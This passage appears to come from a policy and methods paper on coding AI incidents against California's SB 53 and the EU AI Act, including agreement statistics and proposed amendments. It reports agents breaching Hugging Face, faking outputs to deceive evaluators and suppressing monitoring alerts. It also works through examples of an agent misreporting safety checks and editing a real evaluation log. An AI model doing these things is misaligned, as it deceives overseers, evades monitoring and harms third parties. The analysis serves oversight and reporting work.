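Suppose the agents in July had broken into a hospital's servers instead. The break-in took down the system that tracks patients' medication, a nurse worked from an outdated list, and one patient got the wrong dose and spent an extra week on the ward. The models, the test, the safeguards and the agents' reasoning were the same as in the actual incident.

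| Condition | Hugging Face | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury (California clauses 1 and 3) | Not met | Met |
| Weights (California clause 1) | Unknown | Unknown, and the injury would have to result from what happened to the weights |
| Loss of control (California clause 3) | Unknown | Unknown, but now decisive |
| More than 50 people or $1 billion (California clause 2, narrow reading) | Not met | Not met |
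| All conditions of California clause 4 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Serious harm to health (EU) | Not met | Met |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (EU) | Not met | Met only if, for example, the hospital loses records for good |

The EU answer changes from "unknown" to "met" because a longer hospital stay is serious harm to health and an indirect cause is enough. The only open question is who had to report. California's answer depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the Act does not define. If the term covers agents that nobody was directing and that an early intervention had failed to contain, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report, or 24 hours if patients were still in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The fact that this was a test would not have exempted OpenAI, since clause 3 has no exclusion for evaluations.

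The two laws could again give different results if the facts changed slightly. Suppose the hospital notices the intruders and shuts the system down itself, and the dosing error happens during the shutdown. The EU definition still covers the harm, even though the hospital's own decision contributed to it. California requires loss of control "causing" the injury, so a developer could argue that the hospital's decision broke the chain of causation. That argument is not strong, because shutting the system down is a sensible response to an intrusion.

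The developer might also never hear of the injury. OpenAI did not connect its agents with a breach until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. A hospital might announce nothing and log the episode as an outage and a medication error.

### What the databases would keep

Under the AIID's editorial rules, the Hugging Face breach qualifies as an incident because it reached a third party. The record would name OpenAI as both developer and deployer and Hugging Face as the harmed party. Those fields would not show that OpenAI was using an unreleased model internally, or whom the agents deceived. An editor who created the record on July 16 would have had to list the developer as unknown and correct it five days later. The AIID's Incident 1633, which concerns the UK AI Security Institute's tests, also involves GPT-5.6 Sol, so a search by model name could confuse the two.

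The OECD's monitor could instead split the breach into four events, because it has a four-day window for adding articles to an event. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, OpenAI admitted its part on July 21, the two investigations appeared on August 26, and the lawsuit followed on November 16. Each date falls outside the window of the one before. Someone counting reportable events would have to merge the four by hand, and someone searching for OpenAI's incidents could miss the earliest, which would probably not mention OpenAI.

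The false identities would fall under both databases' rules on near misses if a human reviewer rejected the code. The AIID could accept the event as a near harm, because something independent of the system prevented the damage, while the OECD would classify it as a hazard. If the code went through and did damage, both would classify it as an incident. Neither database has a field for the approver's employer, which determines whether clause 4 could apply.

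## Designing the new fields and testing whether coders agree

The overall result for the Hugging Face breach was "unknown" under both laws, but 12 of the 21 conditions coded for it had firm answers. A database that stored only the overall result would lose those answers, so the first decision is what a legal field should store.

### One answer per law, or one per condition

The simplest design adds two yes-or-no fields to each record, "critical safety incident" and "serious incident". The AIID depends on a small group of people, who may not have time to fill in more than that. The fields would also record what most users want to filter by. But a coder who lacks evidence would have to guess, and when two coders disagreed, nobody could tell whether they had read different reports or interpreted the law differently. Cal OES's remark about the breach has the same weakness, because it gives no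 condition that coders could apply to other cases.

Another option is to code every incident against one international definition, most obviously the OECD's, which AIM already applies and which the EU's four harms closely match. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with laws in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They searched the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and counted a reporting duty only if its trigger included at least one harm from the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident. Of their 105 records on incident reporting, 27 are operative provisions that impose or recommend a duty, and 78 are confirmed absences, where a completed search found nothing. This shared test let them compare rules as different as a six-hour cybersecurity deadline in India and a 72-hour rule for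 AI in Brazil's courts.

The study also left out SB 53, whose trigger Schwab and colleagues say has no counterpart in the instruments they mapped. Duties to report near misses failed the shared test, so the data can't distinguish a jurisdiction that has such a duty from one that doesn't. A database whose only legal field was the OECD definition would have the same gap. If a model deceived its developer without hurting anyone, the incident would be coded "no", even if it met every condition of California's clause 4.

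The third design gives each condition its own field and leaves the legal category to a formula:

```
clause      not met   if any condition is not met
            met       if every condition is met
            unknown   otherwise

definition  met       if any clause is met
            not met   if every clause is not met
            unknown   otherwise
```

This is the best of the three, mainly because coders can reuse its answers. They can use one answer about deaths for all three states and the EU, and can derive the OECD category or either reading of clause 2 from the same set of answers. A disagreement between coders can also be traced to one condition and one piece of evidence.

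Coders give about twenty answers per incident instead of two, although many records need far fewer. If a record concerns a robotaxi's driving software, marking the frontier model condition "not met" rules out all four of California's clauses. If nobody was injured, clauses 1 and 3 need no further work. A database with few editors could skip the remaining conditions once a clause is settled, as long as it marked them "unknown" rather than "not met".

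### Volunteers as judges

One objection to this design is that it asks volunteers to make legal judgments. A record with "critical safety incident: met" beside a company's name comes close to an accusation, because a frontier developer that had such an incident and filed nothing may have broken the law. Volunteers working from news stories have neither the developer's logs nor the authority to decide whether it did. A yes-or-no field for each law would make this problem worse, but that is a weak defence of the design.

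A better approach is to store official findings separately from coders' answers. Each finding gets its own entry, which records the authority, date, exact words, section of the law and kind of statement (for Cal OES's remark, a comment at a hearing). If a finding conflicts with the coder's answers, users see both, with dates that may explain the conflict.

Separate storage also means coders answer questions about events, such as "Did the agent alter a log?", as they already do whenever they fill in an incident record. The formula then produces the legal category, which the database can publish as "met (coder's reading)". The words "coder's reading" should be part of the value, because a warning on a help page is lost once someone copies the data into a spreadsheet.

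Whether an event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and whether a company infringed an EU obligation are legal judgements, however the database stores them. Gomez and colleagues argue that the EU's rights clause can't work as a practical trigger until someone has mapped every relevant obligation and decided what would infringe each one. For these two conditions, "unknown" should be the default, and coding either as "met" should require a second coder. Schwab and colleagues used a similar safeguard, in which every AI-assisted record carried a confidence flag and two researchers had to validate any with low confidence.

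### What each entry contains

Each condition needs five pieces of information. The example is the condition on deceptive techniques from the Hugging Face breach.

| Part | What the coder enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The condition, as a statement that is true or false | The model used deceptive techniques |
| Value | Met, not met or unknown | Met |
| Evidence | The source, its date and the passage relied on | August 2026 investigation: more than 96 transcripts with deliberately faked outputs |
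| Confidence | High, medium or low | High |
| Legal text and version | Section, clause and date of the text | California Business and Professions Code 22757.11(d)(4), text in force January 1, 2026 |

An "unknown" can mean that a fact is missing or that the law's meaning is unsettled, and the two need different follow-up. In the same breach, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether agents reached any model weights, but a new document could settle that. Whether fooling an automated scorer counts as deceiving the developer depends on how the statute is read, so more transcripts would not resolve it. The evidence entry for an "unknown" should therefore state whether a fact or an agreed reading of the law is missing. Similarly, Schwab and colleagues recorded "coverage uncertain" wherever they could not complete a search, to distinguish it from a search that found nothing.

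The evidence entry should quote the source rather than summarise it. Popchanovska and colleagues had a language model extract the responses to AI incidents from news articles. A second model compared 375 of the extracted statements with the originals and judged 325 of them faithful. Most of the others had dropped the source's hedging or attribution. That fault is minor in a survey of responses but serious here, because a plaintiff's claim without its "allegedly" looks like a fact, and a coder may enter "met" as a result.

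Confidence applies only to "met" and "not met". It should be high if the answer rests on a primary record or two independent accounts, medium if it rests on one credible account, and low if it rests on an inference or a source with a stake in the answer. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), the paper behind the GMF taxonomy, describes a workflow for reports with little detail, in which annotators look up similar incidents that others have already labelled and draw on experts' technical knowledge. This is a sensible way to guess which technology failed, but a poor basis for coding a legal condition, because one agent hiding its actions is no evidence that a similar agent did. An answer that rests only on resemblance to other incidents should be "unknown".

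Each answer has to cite a legal text because two papers from the same 2026 workshop quote the same SB 53 clause differently. Gomez and colleagues write that a developer must report theft of weights only if it causes "death, bodily injury, or property damage." Sidhu and colleagues quote the clause with only death and bodily injury. Both quotations are accurate, but the longer one comes from the Labor Code version, which creates no duty to report. Coders who worked from different papers would disagree about a theft that led only to fraud, and the disagreement could be traced only if both had cited the section they used.

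Dates need a similar qualifier. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the European Commission's form has separate entries for the start, end and detection of an incident but doesn't define them, so "end" could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They suggest marking each date as known, estimated or unknown. When a reporting deadline runs from discovery, this can help readers tell whether a report was coded as late based on a known detection date or an estimate.

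### Rules for three disputed conditions

Definitions alone rarely settle hard cases, so coders need decision rules with worked examples. Popchanovska and colleagues wrote such rules for the boundaries between their categories and added a table of edge cases, but one example in the table contradicts their rule. The rule places a regulator's fine under legal enforcement and reserves the financial category for compensation and settlements, yet the example gives a $10 million fine both labels. Two careful coders could disagree because one followed the rule and the other followed the example. Rule writers should code every example using only the rules before publishing the rules or the examples.

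The rules below are proposals, and a court could read the statute differently.

| Condition | Met | Not met | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (clause 3) | Someone responsible for the system tried to stop or limit it and failed, even briefly, or the evidence shows that an attempt would have failed | The means of stopping it worked as designed, or would have worked if anyone had used them | Nobody reports an attempt, and nothing shows what one would have achieved |
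| Deceptive techniques (clause 4) | The model gave, changed or withheld a signal in a way that would mislead whoever relied on it, although it had the correct information | The signal was accurate, or the model repeated an error that it had no means of noticing | The reports don't show what information the model had |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception (clause 4) | The model was in training or ordinary use, or the test's purpose was to elicit some other behaviour | The test's purpose was to elicit this deception | It was a test, and its purpose isn't public |

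**Loss of control.** No law offers a ready-made definition. Schwab and colleagues found the same risk worded four ways. Ethics instruments in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people, New South Wales refers to limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches, India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's Code of Practice contains a commitment not to proceed. The study's working definition covers systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, systems that resist or circumvent oversight, and systems that recursively improve themselves. The first part is close to the rule above, but including the last part in clause 3 would be a mistake because a model can improve itself under close supervision.

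Suppose a frontier model steers a delivery robot in a hospital. The robot heads for a patient, a nurse presses the stop button, and the robot halts four seconds later, after breaking the patient's ankle. If the manufacturer's documentation gives a stopping time of four seconds, the control worked as designed and the condition is not met, even if the design was poor. If the robot should have stopped within one second, control failed for three seconds and the condition is met. If nobody has published the stopping time, the coder records "unknown". The coder should also note whose control failed, the hospital's or the developer's.

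**Deception.** Coders judge this condition by the information the model had, not by its intentions. Suppose a coding agent tells its developer's engineers that all 40 safety checks passed, but the log shows that it ran only 32. The agent's own record contained the correct number, so the condition is met. If the checking software wrongly returned "40 passed" and the agent repeated that error, the condition is not met. A harder case is an agent that reports a pass without opening the results. It had no information that any check had failed, but it did have the information that it hadn't looked, so "met" is the better answer, with medium confidence.

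A code of "met" here satisfies only one condition of clause 4. The coder still has to record whom the signal would have misled and whether it served to subvert controls or monitoring. Safety checks at a developer are plausibly a control. If the 40 checks had only tested the colour of a button, the signal would have been just as deceptive, but it would not have subverted controls or monitoring.

**Evaluation setting.** Coders will need this rule often. Schwab and colleagues name three organisations that reported unsanctioned actions by agents during capability tests in July 2026 alone. The difficult cases come from tests that involve deception. Suppose an evaluator builds a simulated office with a simulated monitor and instructs a model to slip past it. The model does so, and it also edits the real log that the evaluator uses to score the test. The exclusion covers slipping past the monitor,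 which the test was meant to elicit, but not editing the log, which nobody meant to elicit and which therefore needs its own entry.

"This behavior" in the statute is better read narrowly, because an evaluator who invites a model to fool a mock monitor learns something new, and possibly alarming, when the model tampers with the real one. A developer could object that the phrase means deception in general, in which case the exclusion would cover both.

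### Other designs from 2026

Three papers from 2026 propose other ways to structure incident data, and they differ in how much anyone tested.

Mengesha and colleagues come closest to coding by condition. An analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. In the question behind their AIID search on chatbots and self-harm, the exposure is US users seeking support from a chatbot. A language model then reads each record and marks the subject and the harmful event separately as true, false or indeterminate. A record is a full match only if both are true. The rule for partial matches would need changing for legal use, because it accepts a record if either part is indeterminate, even if the other is false, whereas a legal clause fails if even one condition is false.

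Their larger proposal is to compare harm with exposure. For the chatbot question, they estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which users sought such support rose from 4 million to 12 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell, and they classify the trend as "mitigating", with a probability of 59% after allowing for uncertainty. The other possible classifications are escalating, concentrating, receding and unclassifiable. A count of events that look reportable should also be adjusted for exposure, since it can double because agents got worse or because twice as many people used them.

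The international escalation framework from Gomez and colleagues is a flowchart of eight criteria. Loss of developer control, help with weapons of mass destruction, and theft of model weights each lead to escalation even if no harm has followed. Another criterion groups small incidents that share a root cause. The team applied the flowchart to ten incidents, then varied the details to see when the result changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to no response.

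One of those three was an alleged plot in India to use ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. A flowchart has to assign every case an outcome, and this one was grouped with the cases that need no response. If the record allowed three values for causation, the case would stay "unknown", and an editor could find it again if court documents later described the suspect's use of a chatbot. A flowchart is better for making fast decisions with little information. The team acknowledges that other assessors might make different judgement calls. Its exercise tested where the criteria break down but did not test whether two people would apply them alike.

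Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the whole field and proposed monitoring guidelines and a reporting template. They describe these as starting points and report no trial with coders. They list how to validate an emerging definition as an open problem. Testing whether coders agree is one partial solution. Agreement can't prove that a definition picks out the right events, but a definition isn't ready for use if competent people apply it differently.

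### Why 94% agreement can be poor

Suppose two coders independently decide whether "deception aimed at the developer" is met in 100 incidents.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 4 | 3 |
| **Coder A: no** | 3 | 90 |

They agree on 94 incidents, so raw agreement is 94%. This is weak evidence that the coding is reliable, because coder B could answer "no" to everything without reading and still agree with coder A on 93 incidents.

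Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Each coder says yes to 7% of incidents and no to 93%. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say yes 0.49% of the time and both would say no 86.49% of the time.

```
expected agreement = 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8698

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)
      = (0.94 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698)
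      ≈ 0.54
```

The coders achieved a little over half of the agreement that was available beyond chance. The lazy coder's kappa would be exactly 0.

Agreement on positives, which leaves out the incidents that both coders marked no, is the figure that matters to anyone using the list of positives. It is twice the number of shared yeses divided by the two coders' total yeses, which here is 8 / 14, or 57%. When one of these coders says yes, there is a 57% chance that the other does too.

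Reportable events are rare in any public database, so raw agreement will nearly always look good. If the category were common, with 47 shared yeses and 47 shared noes out of 100 incidents, the same 94% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.88 and positive agreement of 94%. Positive agreement isn't enough alone either, because it doesn't correct for chance. Two coders who said yes at random to 90% of incidents would have 90% positive agreement.

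High raw agreement can hide disagreement about a rare label. In a study by Popchanovska and colleagues, two people labelled 300 records, and one of the rarest labels was for protections against conflicts of interest. Both applied it to 1 record, only one of them applied it to another 9, and neither applied it to the other 290. Raw agreement was 97%, but kappa was 0.17 and agreement on positives works out at 18%. The pooled kappa across all 32 labels was 0.76, which masks the poor agreement on this one. Legal fields therefore need a separate score for each condition.

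Small numbers make kappa unstable too. If coder B changed one answer in the example from "no" to a "yes" that matched coder A's, kappa would rise from 0.54 to 0.64. By a common approximation, the 95% interval around 0.54 is roughly 0.18 to 0.90. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of security risks with a ranking derived from incidents, and reports a kappa of 0.20 with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. That interval includes zero, so the agreement may be no better than chance.

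### How well coders have agreed so far

No published test of coder agreement covers the legal conditions, so the evidence comes from other ways of classifying AI incidents. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on 150 of them before the coders discussed their answers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts failures in a production service by root cause. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) classifies the steps people took to repair harm, and *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tags security incidents.

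| Study | What coders judged | Between people | Between a language model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 32 types of response, 300 records | Kappa 0.76 | Kappa 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Harm category, 150 incidents | Alpha 0.73 | – |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode, same incidents | Alpha 0.67 | – |
| Jiao and colleagues | Plausible worst case, yes or no, same incidents | Kappa 0.58 | – |
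| Mengesha and colleagues | Injuries involving self-driving cars, three people | Mean kappa 0.56 | Mean kappa 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Chatbots and self-harm, four people | Mean kappa 0.68 | Mean kappa 0.81 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause, 31 incidents | Kappa 0.89 | – |
| *What Comes After Harm?* | Type of repair and who was involved, 200 incidents | 93% and 90% | 87% and 79% |
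| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Open-ended tags, five incidents | Overlap 0.71 | Overlap about 0.55 |

Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa and uses a similar scale. By convention, a value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and a value between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. The percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with the kappas. Overlap means the tags that coders shared divided by all the tags they used.

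Agreement was highest for engineers who chose among four root causes with a tested rulebook. It was much lower where coders had to judge what might have happened, as with the worst-case flags. This suggests that coders will also struggle to agree on "materially increased catastrophic risk", which likewise depends on harm that never occurred. Jiao and colleagues found some of the weakest agreement on the distinction between improper and malicious use, which is largely one of intent. This supports a deception rule that doesn't depend on intentions.

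The language models did well, and in two of the studies they agreed with people more closely than the people agreed with each other. Several of the models are now old, so current ones would probably do better. Mengesha and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *What Comes After Harm?* used GPT-4 Turbo. But a model can score well overall and still do poorly on one part of a question. On the self-driving question, the model's kappa with people was only 0.51 for whether the right kind of harm had occurred, compared with 0.80 between people. This gap was visible only in the separate answers, not in the score for full matches. The test covered two questions with one run of one model, and its designers call it a sanity check.

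A model coder also needs enough information about each incident. By default, the software in that test received only the title, the description and the names of the parties, which can identify a car crash but seldom show whom a model deceived. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) checks consistency by having a model classify each incident three times and keeping the categories that appear at least twice. This reduces random variation, but a model that misapplies a rule will usually do so all three times. For legal fields, an answer that changes between runs should be coded "unknown" and passed to a person.

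Splitting a definition into conditions gives coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agree on each of clause 4's six conditions 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all six for about 74% of incidents. They usually agree more often on the derived result for the whole clause. For example, if both code the frontier-model condition as "not met", they reach the same result for the clause however they code the other five.

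### Piloting and revising a rule

A pilot needs more positives than a random sample will provide. If 1 incident in 50 meets a condition, a random sample of 100 will contain about two positives, which is too few for a meaningful agreement score. Popchanovska and colleagues drew their sample so that each label appeared between 10 and 50 times where the data allowed. A legal pilot could do the same by taking likely positives from the trackers of agent misbehaviour and mixing in near misses and ordinary failures. Kappa depends on how common a category is, so the pilot's kappa would apply to that mixture and not to the whole database. The pilot report should give all four counts in the two-by-two table of coders' answers so that readers can calculate other agreement scores.

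Two coders should then work alone from the same documents and written rules. Popchanovska and colleagues wrote boundary rules but did not include them in the instructions for their annotators and model, so the kappa of 0.76 does not measure whether the rules help. Running half the pilot with the rules and half without them would test this.

Disagreements between coders are more useful than the agreement score, and they should be sorted by cause. If one coder missed a passage, the evidence entry will show the mistake and the rule is fine. If one enters "met" and the other "unknown", they usually demand different amounts of proof, and the standard of evidence needs to be clearer. If both cite the same passage but one enters "met" and the other "not met", the rule is ambiguous. It then needs a new sentence and a new worked example, and the old examples need to be checked against the new sentence.

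*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* offers a model for the whole cycle. Two raters labelled about 20% of 156 incidents with a draft rulebook, reconciled their differences and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. Finally, the team relabelled 31 randomly chosen incidents and compared the results, which produced the kappa of 0.89. Some of those incidents may have been in the pilot. A stricter test would use only new ones, because coders remember the cases they argued about.

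The team should set the passing score before seeing any results. A kappa of 0.80, with agreement on positives of at least 80%, would be reasonable for fields that name companies. A condition that still fails after two revisions probably has a problem that no coding rule can fix, and "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the condition most likely to fail this way. In that case, the database can publish both coders' answers with their evidence and leave the derived category at "unknown".

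## Confidential filings, published totals and changes in the law

Coders can agree on every condition and still miss an incident that a developer described only to the state. According to the Attorney General's suit, as reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported a discovery in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Such behaviour is close to clause 4 of California's definition, needs no victim, and can happen entirely on a developer's own machines. If OpenAI had described it only in a confidential filing, no public database could have recorded it.

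### What stays confidential

The California Public Records Act lets anyone request documents that state agencies hold. SB 53, as enacted, exempts critical safety incident reports submitted to Cal OES, developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports from covered employees. A database editor therefore can't get a filing through a records request. This is a loss for coders, because a developer has to explain in the filing why it thinks an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

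The exemption protects the reports, but anyone who learns of the events can still disclose them. A developer can publish its own account, a victim can go public, or a lawsuit can reveal the facts. The same incident can therefore appear in both a public database and a confidential filing, and nobody outside the government would know that the two match.

The Attorney General or Cal OES may also send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Reports on internal use have tighter protection, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

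California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any limit on public access. The Legislature's justification is that disclosing these reports could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident". The Hugging Face breach illustrates the concern, because the agents exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability. A public filing made before the vulnerability was fixed would have shown other attackers where to look. The justification does not mention trade secrets, although the Act protects them elsewhere. A company filing under clause 4 might have to explain how it trains or monitors a model, which its competitors would like to know.

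These are good reasons to delay or redact a report, but weaker reasons to withhold all of it permanently. Publishing an old filing about a vulnerability that has since been fixed carries little security risk. Under the current rules, outsiders can't check whether Cal OES and the developers interpret the four clauses the same way, or whether developers agree with each other.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to information that model providers submit. These rules require the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, investigations and security interests, among other things. They do not make the existence of a report secret, and the Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed one about the German wiki. A database can therefore sometimes record that an EU report exists even when its contents are not public.

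New York and Illinois copied California's definition, but an exemption from California's public records law does not apply to documents held by the other two states, which have their own freedom-of-information laws. Neither state has any mandatory filings yet, because the duties begin on January 1, 2027. Before relying on a records request in either state, an editor should find the provision that governs incident reports and cite it in the database's documentation. Until then, the value for "filings open to the public" is "unknown".

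### What the annual report will count

Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The state's schedule, the Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a due date every January 1 through 2038 and shows no report filed so far.

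The total will cover incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the preceding report, and that wording creates several traps for anyone comparing it with a database:

- The total follows the date of review. If a model deceives its developer in December 2026 and Cal OES reviews the filing in January, the incident belongs in the 2028 report.
- Because Cal OES may also review reports from the public, the total could include an event that no developer reported.
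- The unit is the incident. An initial report and an amended one about the same event should count once.
- The Act refers to critical safety incidents, which suggests that a cautious filing about an event below the threshold would not count. But the Act doesn't describe any step at which Cal OES rules on that, so the report itself will need to explain what it included.

A later total could also fall even if models behaved the same way. If several large developers chose to comply through a designated federal rule, which would not have to require reports to California, the state's figures might no longer include their incidents.

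The Attorney General has to produce a separate yearly report on what covered employees disclose. Its total can't be added to the Cal OES total, because an employee and a developer may report the same incident, and employees may also report dangers or violations that involve no incident.

### Five incidents and eight records

Suppose the state counts 5 incidents for a period, and a database holds 8 records from the same period that seem to meet the definition. With S for the state's total and D for the database's:

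```
overlap           =  0  to  min(S, D)         =  0 to 5
combined number   =  S + D − overlap          =  8 to 13
```

The two lists contain 8 different events if all 5 of the state's incidents are in the database, and 13 if none are. A database should publish this range, because the two totals alone can't narrow it.

The range should be labeled as a count of events that appear on at least one list. The number of events that developers actually had to report could be below 8, because coders may have misread some of the events in the database, or above 13, because some events may be on neither list.

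Dividing the state's 5 incidents by the database's 8 doesn't give the share of incidents that developers report, because the overlap between the two lists is unknown. The share of the database's 8 that the state also counted could be anything from zero to 63%. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two samples by multiplying the sample sizes and dividing by the overlap. Here, that method would give a total of 8 incidents if the overlap is 5, and 40 if it is 1. It also assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, which is unlikely here because an incident that makes the news probably puts more pressure on a developer to file.

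More detail from the state would narrow the range. In the invented figures below, Cal OES publishes how many incidents fell under each clause and how many involved internal use.

| Group | State | Database | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 3, customer use | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Clause 4, internal use | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Clause 4, customer use | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 3 |

An incident can match only a record in its own group, so the overlap is now at most 3 and the combined number is between 10 and 13. Grouping by clause alone would have capped the overlap at 4. Grouping by month as well could lower the cap again. For example, if the state's clause 4 incident involving customers happened in October and the database's two happened in May and June, that group has no overlap and the combined number is between 11 and 13.

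This works only if Cal OES and the coder put the same event in the same group. Deceptive behaviour can last for weeks, and the state's form has room for one date, so a coder should treat neighbouring months as possible matches. Any record where the clause is in doubt should count as a possible match in both groups.

Every filing already contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, so the state would not have to collect anything new. But publishing these details together could compromise anonymity, because few companies train frontier models. A line reading "July 2026, clause 4, internal use: 1" would make most readers think of OpenAI, rightly or wrongly. Cal OES could avoid this by publishing separate totals for each detail. With the figures above, one list by clause (1 and 4) and another by internal use (3 internal, 2 customer) would still show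 that the overlap is at most 3, and neither would isolate a single event in a single month. Quarterly totals would be safer than monthly ones for the same reason.

These details can show that incidents on the two lists are different, but not that any are the same, so the lower end of the overlap stays at zero. It would help to know how many incidents were already public when Cal OES reviewed them. If the state said 3 of its 5 were public, and the database's editors were confident that they had found every public case, the overlap would be about 3. Publishing that number would reveal nothing about a company's technology, since it only describes press coverage.

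The first report may well give a total of zero, since Cal OES thought the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. The overlap would then be exactly zero and the combined number exactly 8, but the reason for the difference between the two counts would be unclear. Developers may have failed to report, Cal OES may not have finished its reviews, or the coders may be reading the statute too broadly.

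### Proposals from August to November 2026

The definition behind all these counts may soon change. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on August 21, 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI wants the law to require "monitoring" during model training and evaluation to look for potentially serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information.

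This would add a duty to look for incidents and leave the four clauses as they are. It would still affect the counts, because California's 15 days run from discovery, and a developer that doesn't monitor its tests discovers less. If the Legislature went further and made OpenAI's two examples reportable, the result would be a new clause without a harm condition:

```
frontier model AND unauthorised access to
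    (a computer system OR confidential information)
```

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra requirements would raise costs for smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition. His objection is about who should have to monitor, and limiting the duty to large developers could address it. It has little bearing on what should count as an incident.

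California is considering changing the definition of a reportable incident. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's order of September 18 asked agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings. Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so a loss-of-control clause that covered it would have to drop the requirement of death or bodily injury, or replace it with a lesser harm.

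The order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on November 18. The Government Operations Agency developed it in consultation with four outside experts and Cal OES, which had judged the breach too minor to report. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the incident proposal as "Expand safety incident reporting". Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

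The four words suggest removing a condition, most likely the injury condition in clause 3, but they don't specify which one or what would replace it. The new 48-hour deadline leaves the definition unchanged and affects only which reports are late. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, so under the new deadline a filing would have been due on July 22 instead of August 4. The new deadline is also shorter than New York's 72 hours, though New York's period can start earlier.

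Another recommendation would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. This would help coders, perhaps more than intended, because whether control was lost often depends on whether the means of stopping a model worked as designed. A demonstration would put that design on record before any incident.

Eight days before the state's report, the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which gives advice on carrying out SB 53. The paper, written by thirteen people led by Scott Singer, states that California will need to "ensure that sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government". ("Serious incidents" has its everyday meaning here, not the EU's.) It also lists how to triage information about incidents among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for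 years. These points concern what a filing contains and which filings officials read first, and neither adds or removes a legal condition. Their most likely effect is therefore a form with more than four items. The advice may carry some weight at Cal OES, where one of the co-authors now works.

| Proposal | Conditions added | Conditions removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | None; a duty to monitor | None |
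| Governor's order, September | Possibly a wider meaning of loss of control | Probably death or bodily injury in clause 3 |
| Carnegie Endowment, November | None; better information in reports | None |
| State report, November | Not settled | Probably at least one harm condition |

SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". A new compute threshold would affect all four clauses. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, which coders currently struggle to do. Its recommendations go to the Legislature and do not change the law by themselves. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation,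 according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting" into law. Until they change the law, the 2025 text applies.

### Recoding after an amendment

A database that stores an answer for each condition can be updated for most amendments without anyone rereading old news stories. It needs an entry for each version of the law, with the section, the dates in force and the formula. The second version here is hypothetical.

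```
CA-1   22757.11(d)(3), in force from January 1, 2026
       frontier model AND loss of control AND causation
       AND (death OR bodily injury)

CA-2   22757.11(d)(3), in force from January 1, 2028
       frontier model AND loss of control
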